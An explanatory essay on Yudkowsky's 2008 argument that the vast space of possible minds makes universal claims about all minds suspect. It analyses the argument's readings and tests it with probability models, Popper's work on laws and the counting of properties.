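# The combinatorial argument that universal claims about all possible minds are almost surely false

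## What does the argument say, and where was it made?

In June 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, published a short blog post about the range of possible minds. He argued that this range is so wide that people should be very reluctant to make claims about every mind in it. Even if we consider only minds that can be described in a trillion bits, a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. Readers can draw conclusions of very different strength from that number, the strongest being that any claim about all possible minds is almost surely false.

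### Designs and claims

A bit is either 0 or 1. Three bits can form eight different strings, from 000 to 111, and each further bit doubles the count, so n bits can form 2^n strings. Every computer program is a string of bits. If a program could produce a mind, or if a long enough file could describe one exactly, then a string of bits can represent a mind. A *design* here means a full specification of a mind, written as a string of bits. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy explicitly equates all minds with software and argues that there are infinitely many of them.

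*Mind design space* is the set of all possible minds, pictured as a space where each point is one design. The wiki entry *Mind design space* on LessWrong, the community site that grew out of Yudkowsky's posts, uses the phrase "configuration space of possible minds".

The argument concerns two kinds of claim about the space of possible minds. A *universal claim* has the form "every mind has property X", and one exception refutes it. For example, a single incurious mind would refute the claim that every mind is curious, but a million curious minds would not prove it. An *existential claim* has the form "at least one mind has property X", and one instance proves it, however many other minds lack X.

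Denying a universal claim produces an existential claim, and vice versa. "Not every mind does X" means the same as "some mind does not do X", which logicians write as ¬∀m X(m) ⇔ ∃m ¬X(m), where m ranges over minds. "No mind does X" is also a universal claim, since it means that every mind fails to do X, and its denial is "at least one mind does X". The two halves of Yudkowsky's argument, one about universal claims and the other about existential claims, therefore make the same point. Any design that would refute "every mind is curious" would also prove "some mind is not curious".

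### The post of 25 June 2008

The post belongs to a long series that Yudkowsky wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*, part of a later project to reread the series in order, dates the post to 25 June 2008. The preceding post was about how alike all human minds are.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, begins with people asking him what artificial intelligences will be like and what they will do. He calls this a trick question because it assumes that AIs form a natural class, a group whose members have enough in common that learning about some tells you about the rest. He says humans are such a class because they share one brain architecture. He compares "AI", which covers everything else that could think, to a word for everything that is not a duck.

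Yudkowsky illustrates the contrast with ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria and has hardly changed in two billion years. Evolution conserves a gene once many other genes depend on it, because a mutation in it tends to break whatever relies on it. Humans and petunias therefore still share this machinery. Two AI designs need not have even that much in common, and Yudkowsky concludes that they might be "less similar to each other than you are to a petunia".

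Phil Goetz, a commenter under *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but called this reasoning invalid. He wrote that ATP synthase is a building block, and that one can build very different things from the same Lego bricks. He parodied the reasoning by arguing that because the word "the" is identical in English poems, novels and legal documents and has not changed in centuries, two works of literature from different countries might be less alike than *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu. Another commenter asked why two works from different cultures could not differ that much. The reply was that they could but usually don't, and that "world literature" is a perfectly good category.

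Goetz is right that a shared component is little evidence of overall similarity. A human and a petunia with the same ATP synthase still differ in nearly everything a psychologist would want to know. But Yudkowsky hedged his claim with "might be", and two designs with no common ancestor may lack even shared components. The objection is stronger against Yudkowsky's claim that AIs are not a natural class, because a very wide category can still have typical members. It doesn't affect the count of designs, which doesn't depend on ATP synthase.

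Yudkowsky then maps the possible minds as a sphere. All humans fit into a tiny dot. Around the dot is an ellipse of "transhuman" minds, which might be much smarter than humans but would still be people in a recognisable sense. A wider region holds the "posthuman" minds that transhumans might grow into, and the rest of the sphere holds minds-in-general, including AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere sits inside a larger space of optimisation processes, roughly the processes that push the world towards some outcomes rather than others. Yudkowsky places natural selection outside the sphere, and arguably AIXI too, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. The map is only a picture, with no rule for measuring how much of the sphere a given group of minds fills.

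He then states what he calls his primary moral, which is to "resist the temptation to generalize over all of mind design space". To support it, he considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. This *trillion-bit bound* makes a space that may be infinite finite, so he can count the possible minds in it. He says that every universal generalisation about the minds inside the bound has "two to the trillionth power chances to be falsified", while every existential generalisation has "two to the trillionth power chances to be true".

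A trillion bits, 10^12, is 125 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The number of different files of that size is another matter. Some 300 bits already allow more strings than there are atoms in the observable universe, by the usual estimate of about 10^80 atoms. The number 2^(10^12) has about 301 billion digits, and printing it at 3,000 digits to the page would take around 100 million pages. (Strictly, "a trillion bits or less" takes in all the shorter strings too, which nearly doubles the total. At this size a doubling hardly matters.)

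Yudkowsky bases a piece of advice on the two sentences about chances. He advises against universal claims, which say either that all minds do something or that no minds do it. The advice does not apply to claims about some minds, most minds, or minds of a particular kind.

He thinks people make such claims mainly because they put themselves in the other mind's place and imagine what they would do. The answer is generally wrong because it is anthropomorphic, that is, modelled on a human, though it is correct for at least one mind, their own. The same habit leads people to deny that some minds are possible. Someone imagines a mind doing a thing, thinks of reasons they would never do it themselves, and concludes that no such mind can exist, as if a ghost in the machine would read over its own source code and reject it.

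This diagnosis supports the advice whether the space of possible minds holds a thousand designs or 2^(10^12), because a belief about all minds that comes from imagining oneself in their place is poor evidence about minds unlike one's own. The diagnosis does not count against a universal claim reached in another way, such as by proof.

Yudkowsky's boldest claim, near the end of the post, is that for "almost any kind of logically consistent property" one can think of, some mind in the space will have it. He concludes that one has to discuss what a mind does as the causal result of how that particular mind works, because another mind somewhere works differently. He closes by noting that, to avoid this conclusion, a person can always declare that whatever behaves otherwise is "by definition" not a mind, and he says he has seen people try it.

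The text has barely changed since. The later book edition, which spells the title *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, keeps the bound, the chances and the qualifiers, with small corrections to the grammar.

### Earlier versions

Most of the ideas in the 2008 post were older, though the counting argument seems to have been new. In his first long treatment of the subject, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to identify, one at a time, features of thought that belong to humans alone "rather than minds in general". For example, a human who is punched in the nose punches back, or has to hold back from doing so. A young AI has no such reflex. To invent retaliation for itself, Yudkowsky argues, it would have to work out several things that intelligence does not automatically provide: that the fist was aimed, that the attacker wanted to do damage, that the two of them are opposed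 like chess players, and that hitting back might change how others behave in future.

That is an argument from mechanism. It explains the machinery behind one human trait, then describes a mind without that machinery. This is slow and covers only one trait, but it gives the reader a sketch of an actual exception. The 2008 counting argument covers every trait at once but gives no example of an exception.

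A year later Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, wrote that humans "are not good examples of minds-in-general", and gave the evolutionary reasoning he would later use to argue that humans occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds. Suppose an eye needs five parts, each with its own gene, and each gene occurs independently in 20 per cent of a population. Then only one individual in 3,125 is born with a complete eye, and a trait that rare offers little evolutionary advantage. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly every member of the species carries all the parts. Yudkowsky (2006) repeated the calculation with ten genes at 50 per cent, which gives one in 1,024. Like the trillion-bit count, this calculation multiplies independent choices, but he uses it to explain why members of a species are alike. In a species that mixes its genes in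 each generation, too many independent choices would stop the machinery from working. Designs that do not draw on a common gene pool face no such pressure to be alike.

The 2006 text is a draft chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published (Yudkowsky, 2008). Its section on "the width of mind design space" mentions ATP synthase and the petunia, and includes a simpler map on which humans sit inside a small circle representing all biological life. The section contains no bound or count. It ends by concluding from the map that this enormous space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning".

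The chapter also gives the fullest version of the diagnosis. Old science-fiction magazines showed insect-like monsters carrying off human women. Yudkowsky remarks that the illustrators saw the women as attractive without considering the insects' point of view, and probably never reasoned that all minds are wired alike and that giant insects must therefore find women attractive. He also cites some experimental support, a 1996 study by Barrett and Keil. People who professed that God can be in many places at once still retold stories about God as though he were in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group, who heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer named Uncomp, made the same kind of mistake to a lesser degree. The experiment shows that people can hold the right opinion about an alien mind and still picture a human one, but it doesn't show which claims about all minds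 are false.

### The Arbital restatement

*Mind design space is wide*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives a later and more careful version of the argument. It counts design choices instead of bits. If designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no decisions, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 distinct designs. A claim of the form "every possible mind design has property P" then has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one design has P has that many chances to be true. This number has about 301 million digits. The 2008 total is this number raised to the thousandth power, but the argument seems to work equally well with either.

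The Arbital article concludes that a universal claim about all possible AIs is "much more dubious" than a claim about at least one. It also concedes, as the 2008 post does not, that the size of the space doesn't stop anyone from thinking about properties that *most* designs might have. A claim about most designs requires a weighting (a measure, in mathematics) that sets how much each design counts, and the article does not propose one.

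It does draw a hopeful corollary. If a property seems likely to hold for most minds and people dislike it, they can "maybe" find a special design that lacks it. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in the 2006 chapter. Nobody can predict whether an arbitrary computational system performs even simple multiplication, he noted, but engineers still build reliable multiplying chips because they choose designs they understand. An engineer needs only one good design. The "maybe" is warranted, though, because a count of designs does not show that the wanted exception exists or where to find it.

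### Three readings

Calling a claim "almost surely false" gives it a probability. In mathematics "almost surely" means with probability one, and in everyday use it means with a probability very close to one. Yudkowsky gave no probability of either kind. He uses "chance to be falsified" to mean a place where an exception might turn up. The number of such places doesn't by itself determine how likely an exception is, just as a person with a million lottery tickets won't win if they are all for last week's draw.

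Yudkowsky's actual words support weaker conclusions. On the *cautionary reading*, the argument is advice not to generalise over all minds without a reason. This reading is closest to the text, since Yudkowsky himself phrases his primary moral as "resist the temptation". It is compatible with true universal claims, provided that somebody has grounds for them, and with a *conditional universal claim*, which concerns only the minds that meet a stated condition, as in "every mind that can do A has B".

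On the *existence reading*, the argument's conclusion is that almost any logically consistent property belongs to some possible mind. The post does make this claim, with two qualifiers. "Almost any" allows for exceptions, and "logically consistent" excludes properties that a mind could not have without contradiction. Even so, if a mind without curiosity involves no contradiction, then the space of possible minds probably contains one, which would make "every mind is curious" false. Yudkowsky relied on this reading the next day in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, where he denied that any argument could persuade every possible mind.

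On the *probability reading*, any given universal claim about minds is almost surely false, because so many designs could contradict it. This reading goes beyond Yudkowsky's post. It requires a further premise about how likely each design is to be an exception, which he did not supply.

The count is easy to treat as a probability, and a commenter called Shmi did so in a discussion under the 2012 rerun. Shmi quoted the sentence about two to the trillionth power chances, said it came to mind whenever people worried about simulated beings under torture, and asked, "What are the odds of it happening?" Shmi reasoned that torture, as humans understand it, is a tiny fraction of all possible programs, so the worry was premature. Another commenter, DanielLC, put the odds at around 100 per cent.

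Shmi's question was about a future event, not a universal claim, but the step has the same form. It is a *counting argument*, an inference from the share of possibilities that have some property to the probability that an actual case has it. In the same thread, below MinibearRex's post, the commenter wedrifid objected that the odds have almost nothing to do with the share of mind design space that such machines occupy, because people would build one on purpose, or by a small error while aiming at something good, rather than pick it at random from the space.

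## Does a vast number of cases make a universal claim improbable?

The probability reading needs a probability model, meaning a set of assumptions about how likely each design is to be an exception and how the designs' chances depend on one another. Neither *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* nor Arbital supplies one, and the conclusion depends heavily on the model. If a claim could fail in a million independent cases, it is almost certainly true when the probability of failure in each case is one in a trillion, and almost certainly false when that probability is one in a thousand.

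### A coin toss for every mind

In May 2013 a LessWrong commenter called DaFranker built such a model while defending Yudkowsky's claim that no argument could persuade every possible mind. He supposed that any statement X about a mind has a 50 per cent chance of being true of each mind. X is then true of the first two minds with probability 1/4, and of the first three with probability 1/8. Each further mind halves the probability, so X is true of all N minds with probability 2^-N.

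DaFranker's numbers contain some slips. He applied the rule to 10^12 minds and got 1/2^12, or one in 4,096, which is the right answer for twelve minds. For a trillion minds the answer is 2^-(10^12). But the trillion is a limit on bits, which allows about 2^(10^12) designs, so the figure he needed is 2^-(2^(10^12)). Written as a decimal, it would start with so many zeros that the *number* of zeros has about 301 billion digits. He also put the chance that at least one mind has X at 2^12/(2^12 + 1). For N minds it should be 1 − 2^-N, which is 4,095 in 4,096 for twelve minds. The correct figures support his conclusion far more strongly than the ones he gave.

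DaFranker's opponent replied that no believer in a universally compelling argument would accept the 50 per cent figure. DaFranker answered that the figure was only an illustration. He wrote that any probability other than 0 or 1 has the same effect, because the chance that X holds of every mind keeps falling as the number of minds grows. He admitted to a hidden assumption, that there are enough minds, and the probability of X is low enough, for repeated multiplication to make the overall chance very small. He thought this very reasonable because there are already more than seven billion known minds, and it is unlikely that even one of them holds a randomly chosen moral belief. His example was the belief that looking at jello is immoral for three hours, starting five days and seven minutes after every new moon.

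### The general formula

DaFranker's reply relies on a simple probability rule. Let p be the probability that a given design lacks X. Each design then has X with probability 1 − p, and if the designs are independent, all N of them have it with probability (1 − p)^N. For small p, this is very close to e^(-pN), where e is about 2.718 and pN is the expected number of designs that lack X.

Suppose there are a million designs, each with an independent probability p of being an exception. If p is one in 100,000, the expected number of exceptions is ten, and the probability that the universal claim is true is only about 0.00005. If p is one in a million, the expected number is one and the probability is 0.37. If p is one in 100 million, the expected number is 0.01 and the probability is 0.99. With N designs, the claim is very likely to be true only if p is far smaller than 1/N.

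With N at 2^(10^12), p therefore has to be far below 2^-(10^12), which is the chance of tossing a coin a trillion times and matching every bit of a 125-gigabyte file chosen beforehand. If only one design in 10^100 were an exception, the expected number of exceptions would still have about 301 billion digits. Given his assumptions, then, DaFranker is right that the 50 per cent doesn't matter.

The vast number of designs that a trillion bits allow matters in practice only when exceptions are extremely rare but still possible. If p is 1/2, twenty independent designs are enough to bring the universal claim's probability below one in a million, and the rest of mind design space makes no practical difference.

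### When p might be zero

If X follows from being a mind, no design lacks it. Then p is exactly zero, and (1 − 0)^N equals 1 for every N. DaFranker excluded this case by ruling out probabilities of 0 and 1. But people who assert a universal claim about minds usually mean that minds *must* have the property, which is the case he excluded.

Multiplying the probabilities would still be a mistake even if, as he could answer, nobody is entitled to be certain and each mind should therefore get a probability below 1 of having X. Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that X is a necessary feature of minds, so that p is 0, and that X is merely common, with one mind in a hundred lacking it. For this person, any particular mind has X with probability 0.995. Raising 0.995 to the power of 10,000 gives about 2 in 10^22 as the chance that ten thousand minds all have X, but the right answer is about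 one half. If X is necessary, all ten thousand have it, and if X is merely common, almost certainly some of them lack it. The chance that they all have X is therefore about the same as the chance that X is necessary, and it stays at about one half however many minds are added.

Multiplying the probabilities was a mistake because the ten thousand cases were not independent. Two cases are independent when learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. Here, a single exception would show that X is common but not universal, which would lower the probability that each of the other minds has it.

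For a more familiar example, suppose a thousand scribes each copy a page by hand, and each has a one in a hundred chance of making an error. The chance that all thousand copies are correct is about 4 in 100,000. Now suppose a printer makes a thousand copies from a single plate, and the plate has a one in a hundred chance of containing an error. The chance that all thousand copies are correct is now 99 in 100. Each copy is as reliable as before, but the printed copies are all correct if the plate is.

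More generally, if N designs fall into k independent groups whose members either all have X or all lack it, the formula becomes (1 − p)^k. If some property depended on only 20 of the trillion bits, there would be at most 2^20 groups (about a million), however many designs the other bits could produce. Possible minds have at least some things in common that could make their properties correlated. They all have to qualify as minds, and the same mathematics limits all of them.

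Assuming independence with a known p also means that examining some minds can't teach us anything about the others. On the coin-toss model, someone who examined a billion randomly chosen minds and found X in every one should still give the next mind a 50 per cent chance of having X. Few people would reason this way about minds or anything else.

### More chances and fewer failures

DaFranker's reply also holds p fixed as N grows. In some cases, though, a larger space makes each exception less likely. Random graphs are a standard example. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. To make a random graph with n points, we toss a coin for each pair and join the pair if the coin lands heads. One universal claim about this graph is that every pair of points has a common neighbour, a third point joined to both.

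With 10 points there are 45 pairs, so the claim has 45 chances to be false. For any one pair, each of the other 8 points is a common neighbour with probability 1/4, since two coins both have to land heads. The probability that none of the 8 is a common neighbour is (3/4)^8, or about 0.1. On average, about 4.5 of the 45 pairs therefore have no common neighbour, and the claim is usually false.

With 100 points there are 4,950 pairs, which gives the claim 110 times as many chances to fail. But each pair now has 98 possible common neighbours, and the probability that all of them fail is (3/4)^98, less than one in a trillion. The expected number of failing pairs, which is the sum of their separate probabilities of failing, is about 3 in a billion. The probability that at least one pair fails, making the claim false, can't exceed that sum, whether or not the failures are independent. Each new point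 adds pairs that could fail, but it also gives every existing pair another possible common neighbour, and each pair's probability of failing shrinks much faster than the number of pairs grows.

The same thing can happen among strings of bits. Many short strings contain no ten-bit pattern more than once, but every string of 1,034 bits or more must repeat one, because it has at least 1,025 places where a pattern can start and there are only 1,024 different patterns. The claim that some ten-bit pattern repeats is therefore true of all 2^(10^12) strings that are exactly a trillion bits long. This is no help in psychology, but the claim has as many cases in which it could fail as any claim about the minds those strings describe.

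Whole numbers provide an even larger supply of cases. For every whole number n, n^3 − n is a multiple of 6. Somebody who knew only that one number in six is a multiple of 6 might give each n a chance of 1/6, multiply, and conclude that the claim is hopeless. But n^3 − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), the product of three consecutive numbers. At least one of the three is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is always a multiple of 6. The claim has infinitely many chances to be false, and it is a theorem. (Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will halt is a theorem of the same kind about software.)

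Other claims about whole numbers hold in a very large number of cases and then fail. In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya discussed the claim, now known as Pólya's conjecture, that up to any given number, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has three. C. Brian Haselgrove proved the conjecture false in 1958, and it first fails at 906,150,257.

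Pólya's conjecture supports the cautionary reading, because it shows that a long run of successes can be weak evidence for a universal claim, but it doesn't support the probability reading. The conjecture and the theorem about n^3 − n cover the same infinite set of numbers, so the number of cases can't explain why one is false and the other true. The difference is that we can explain why the theorem holds for every number.

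Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, lies between the two. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) use it as their main example of a universal generalisation in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. Nobody has proved it, but computers have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10^18. It resembles the random graph in that larger even numbers tend to be the sum of two primes in more ways. For example, 8 can be written as such a sum in only one way, while 50 can be in four. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau judge it highly unlikely that the conjecture is false, even though almost all of its infinitely many cases remain unchecked.

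### Three starting points for the same claim

Usually nobody knows whether X is a necessary feature of minds, or what share of minds has it if it isn't. A model therefore has to start from a *prior*, a probability for each possibility before any evidence comes in. The probability that all N minds have X depends heavily on the prior, as the table shows for three different priors.

| Prior | Formula | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 2^(10^12) |
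|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cases, each with a 1/2 chance of X | 2^-N | 0.001 | 9 × 10^-302 | practically 0 |
| Unknown share of minds with X, every share equally likely | 1/(N + 1) | 0.09 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| Weight c = 0.1 on X being a law, the rest spread evenly over the shares | c + (1 − c)/(N + 1) | 0.18 | 0.101 | 0.1 |

DaFranker uses the independent prior, which assumes that the share of minds with X is known. The uniform prior drops that assumption. It treats each of the N + 1 possible numbers of minds with X, from 0 to N, as equally likely, so the probability that all N have X is 1/(N + 1). The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys used this prior for finite populations, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) explains. For a thousand minds, it makes the universal claim about 10^298 times as probable as the coin-toss model does,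 but for the whole of mind design space the probability is still practically zero.

Unlike the coin-toss model, the uniform prior allows learning from past cases. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it in the eighteenth century to derive his rule of succession, which says that after n cases that all have X, the next one has X with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the probability of an eleventh is 11/12. But the probability that a long run of further cases will all have X remains low. The chance that the next eleven all have it is only one half, and for an endless run it is zero. Augustus De Morgan gave another example in 1847. If somebody has examined 100 instances without an exception and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest being the same.

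De Morgan wrote that this result is "at variance with all our notions", and he did not conclude that general laws are improbable. He explained that the calculation assumes we know nothing except the instances, so its probabilities are "merely minima, which may be augmented by other sources of knowledge". Wagenmakers and colleagues report that Jeffreys also objected, writing that the low confidence Laplace's rule gives "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

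The prior in the table's last row avoids this problem. It sets aside some weight c for the possibility that X is a law with no exceptions, and spreads the remainder over the possible shares. The universal claim then has a probability of at least c, however large N is. Increasing N only shrinks the probability added by the other possibilities, in which all N minds would have X by luck.

The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a version of this in 1932. If c is one half, then n successes without an exception raise the probability of the law to (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next eleven cases all have X is 23/24, where Laplace's rule gave one half. A sceptic who starts with c at one in a thousand would find the law about as likely as not after a thousand successes, and 99.9 per cent probable after a million. The size of the whole population doesn't appear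 in the calculation.

These updates assume that the observed cases are a fair sample of the whole, and no such sample of possible minds exists. Every mind that anyone has studied closely belongs to a human, an animal related to humans, or a machine that humans built. Even if billions of people share a trait, that is poor evidence about minds in general, which was Yudkowsky's point about anthropomorphism. Most of the support for a law about all minds has to come from somewhere else, such as an argument about what a mind needs in order to work.

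Haldane's example shows how knowledge of a mechanism can give a reason to assign probability to a single exact value. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) explain it in detail in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*. The plant *Primula sinensis* has twelve pairs of chromosomes of roughly equal size, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes eleven times out of twelve. When they do, a cross between plants reshuffles the two traits in exactly half of the offspring on average. When they lie on the same chromosome, the rate can be anything from zero to a half. Haldane therefore assigned a probability of 11/12 to the exact value of one half and spread the remaining 1/12 over the lower values. He then imagined that 160 of 400 seedlings showed the reshuffled traits, which lowered the probability of the exact value from 11/12 to about 0.028.

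Anyone who assigns a c to a claim about minds needs a reason of that sort, and for most claims nobody has one. "Every mind prefers even numbers to odd ones" should get a very small c, and the claim is almost certainly false. The same goes for DaFranker's belief about jello. The probability reading is right in these cases because nothing about being a mind seems to require the property. When a property might be required, whether the claim is probable depends on how strong the argument for the requirement is, and the number of designs doesn't matter.

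### Do laws of nature have probability zero?

Philosophers of science had already spent decades on a dispute of the same form about laws of nature. Karl Popper argued in the appendices to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that in an infinite universe any universal law has a *logical probability* of zero. By this he meant its probability on logical grounds alone, before any evidence.

Popper treated a law such as "all swans are white" as an endless conjunction: the first thing is not a non-white swan, nor is the second, and so on. If each thing is as likely as not to fit the law, then n things all fit it with probability 1/2^n, which tends to zero as n grows. He conceded that one half may be too low for a law of nature but thought this didn't matter, because any probability short of one leads to the same limit. DaFranker made the same argument about minds. Popper also gave a version with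 the uniform prior, where the probability is 1/(n + 1), which also tends to zero. He added that a finite universe gives practically the same result if it is large enough.

The first version depends mainly on the assumption that the cases are independent, which Popper defended. He argued that, in the absence of any information, logic gives no reason to think that one case bears on another. Assuming otherwise would mean postulating something like a causal connection between them, which is a hypothesis about the world and not part of pure logic. His defence is reasonable for swans if probability has to come from logic alone. But it doesn't follow that someone who has information, or merely suspects a connection, should also treat the cases as independent.

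Popper concluded that probability is the wrong measure of a good theory, not that scientists should stop proposing laws. He thought a bold theory is improbable because it rules out a great deal, and should be judged by its *corroboration*, the severity of the tests it has survived. On his view, a law can have probability zero and still be an excellent guess. So someone can accept the multiplication and all its assumptions, and still reject the advice not to make universal claims.

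Other philosophers thought that the result counted against the premises. Bruce Langtry remarked that one might have expected Popper to avoid the conclusion by questioning the assumption of independence. He pointed out that if all contingent universal statements have probability zero, logical probability can't track how much a theory asserts in the way that most of Popper's book suggests. Popper tried to address this problem with a "fine structure" that ranks statements whose probabilities are all zero.

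Contessa argues in *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws* that two of the three assumptions behind Popper's main proof can be challenged. *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws* (2006), a reply in the same journal issue, argues that Popper was attacking the equation of probability with confirmation, and that his argument doesn't require an infinite universe.

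Rudolf Carnap, the leading figure in inductive logic at the time, reached a similar result without assuming that cases are independent. In his system, each observed instance raises the probability of the next one, as in Laplace's rule, but a universal law in an infinite universe still has probability zero. No evidence can raise that probability, because Bayes's theorem multiplies the earlier probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times any factor is zero. Carnap accepted this and held that people who rely on a law need only be confident about its next few instances. An engineer who builds a bridge needs the laws of mechanics to hold for that bridge, not for the whole universe. This does little to support claims about all possible minds, because Yudkowsky's question is whether an exception exists anywhere in the space of minds.

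Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch had answered the zero result before Popper published his proof. In three papers between 1919 and 1923, they proposed giving general laws a positive prior probability of their own. Etz and Wagenmakers credit them with the idea that Haldane later turned into a concrete calculation. Wrinch and Jeffreys argued that scientists do become confident of laws by testing them, which would be impossible if the prior probability were zero, so it must be greater than zero.

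Popper objected that there are infinitely many possible laws, and that the probabilities of laws which contradict each other can't add up to more than one, so almost all of them must have a probability close to zero. Wrinch and Jeffreys had seen this, and proposed to order the laws by simplicity and give them shrinking probabilities, such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Popper argued that simpler laws are instead less probable. "All planets move in circles" is simpler than "all planets move in ellipses", but a circle is a special kind of ellipse, so the simpler law can't be more probable. He held that even a rival law restricted to ellipses that are *not* circles is still more probable than the circle law, because more possible orbits are compatible with it.

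The point about special cases is sound. If every circle counts as an ellipse, the law about ellipses must be at least as probable as the law about circles. But when Popper compares circles with non-circular ellipses, he infers a higher probability from a larger number of possibilities, and the two sides were disputing whether that kind of counting argument is valid. His point that the total weight is limited does apply to minds. "Every mind is curious" and "no mind is curious" can't both have a c above one half, and anyone who gives large weights to dozens of incompatible laws about minds has made an arithmetical mistake. Jeffreys allowed for such pairs in 1933, when he gave a third of the weight to "all", a third to "none" and a third to everything in between.

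In the 1960s the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka built a system for assigning probabilities to universal laws. A universal law states that some kind of thing has no members. For example, "all swans are white" means that there are no non-white swans. Hintikka gave a positive probability to each complete list of which possible kinds have members and which do not. If observers then see many individuals but only a few kinds, most of the probability shifts to the list on which only those kinds have members, and so to the laws that list implies. Carnap's system is the limiting case in which the evidence needed to establish a law becomes infinite.

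Colin Howson challenged the zero result in a 1973 paper called "Must the Logical Probability of Laws Be Zero?". Hintikka's system is enough to show that the answer is no. The rules of probability allow a law to have a positive probability in an infinite universe, so an argument that the probability is zero needs a further premise, such as independence or a uniform prior.

### Possible minds are not like swans

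The comparison between laws about swans or planets and claims about minds fails in one important respect. Popper's proof assumes that each individual could have the property or lack it. A white swan might have been black, so every swan had some chance of breaking the law, and the law could still have turned out true. Mind design space, by contrast, already contains every possible design within the bound. If a mind without X is possible and can be specified in a trillion bits, it is one of those designs. The universal claim is then false, and no probabilities need to be multiplied to show this. If a mind without X is impossible, none of the designs is an exception to the claim.

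The probability we give a universal claim such as "every mind has X" therefore reflects our uncertainty about one question, whether a mind could lack X, rather than about 2^(10^12) separate questions. The bound on length matters somewhat, because a higher bound is more likely to include an exception if one is possible. But someone with good grounds for a 10 per cent probability that no mind could lack X should give "every mind has X" a probability of at least 10 per cent, whether the space holds ten designs or 2^(10^12).

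## If most properties are not shared by all minds, is a given claim probably false?

Another version of the argument counts properties instead of multiplying probabilities. It starts from a theorem, which doesn't assume independence, that almost no property belongs to every mind. It then concludes that a property someone names, such as curiosity, probably doesn't belong to every mind either, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

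### Counting properties

Suppose three bits were enough to specify a mind. There would be eight designs, from 000 to 111. For counting purposes, a property is the set of designs that have it, so "the first bit is 1" is the set of 100, 101, 110 and 111. Each of the eight designs can be either in or out of a set, so there are 2^8, or 256, properties. One of them holds of all eight designs, one holds of none, and the other 254 hold of some designs but not all.

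One of the 256 properties therefore holds of every design, and 255 hold of at least one. Most properties, 182 of the 256, hold of around half the designs (three, four or five).

N designs have 2^N properties, and exactly one of these is universal. With four bits there are 16 designs, and one property in 65,536 is universal. With ten bits, the fraction is about one in 10^308. Under the trillion-bit bound, N is about 2^(10^12), so the number of properties is about 2^(2^(10^12)).

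The theorem is not specific to minds. The solar system's eight planets also have 256 properties in this sense, only one of which belongs to all eight. Yet many statements are true of all the planets. Each orbits the Sun, is nearly round and has less mass than the Sun. These are three different claims, but they count as one property because they are true of the same eight planets.

The same happens with the three-bit designs. "At least two of the bits match" is true of all eight, because there are three bits and only two possible values. "The number of 0s differs from the number of 1s" is also true of all eight, because three is odd. The count shows that only one set contains every design, but it doesn't show how many of the claims people might make correspond to that set.

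### From a random property to a particular claim

If we draw one of the 256 properties at random, the chance that it is universal is 1/256. This is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each mind to decide whether it has the property, so the calculation is DaFranker's multiplication applied to eight minds. He had to assume the 50 per cent chance, whereas here it follows from drawing the property at random. But to apply this result to curiosity, we would have to treat curiosity as a random draw from all possible properties.

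For example, only one of the 10,000 possible four-digit codes unlocks a given phone, so a stranger who types four random digits has one chance in 10,000. The owner faces the same 10,000 codes but succeeds nearly every time, because the owner has a reason for typing those four digits.

Claims about minds differ from random draws partly because they are short. At eight bits per character, a 100-character sentence takes 800 bits, so there are at most 2^800 such sentences. Most of the 2^N properties follow no pattern and can only be stated by listing which designs have them, which takes about N bits. For all of mind design space, that list would be about 2^(10^12) bits long. The properties a person could put into words are therefore a tiny share of the total, and we may learn nothing about them from a fact about nearly all properties. "Curious" and "not curious" can't both belong to every mind,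 so in a language that can negate any property, at most half of the properties it can express are universal. That limit is still far higher than 2^-N, the universal share of all 2^N properties.

Restricting claims to a particular form can also greatly change the share that are universal. Suppose we count only claims about the three-bit designs that have the form "A or B", where A and B each state the value of one bit. There are six options for A and six for B, so there are 36 claims. Six of them are true of every design, such as "the first bit is 0 or the first bit is 1". Limiting ourselves to this form raises the share of universal claims from 1/256 to 1/6. With designs of a trillion bits, the share for this form is one in two trillion, which is small but vastly larger than one in 2^N. These universal claims are trivial, but they show that the share is undefined until we specify which claims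 we are counting.

The step from a share of properties to a probability relies on the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probability to each possibility when we have no reason to favour any of them. Laplace built the same condition into his definition of probability. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities, and we can't work out which division to use by counting properties. If the 256 properties are equally likely, a property is universal with probability 1/256. If each possible *number* of designs with the property, from zero to eight, is equally likely, the probability is 1/9. If we divide the cases into "all", "none" and "some but not all", it is 1/3 however many designs there are.

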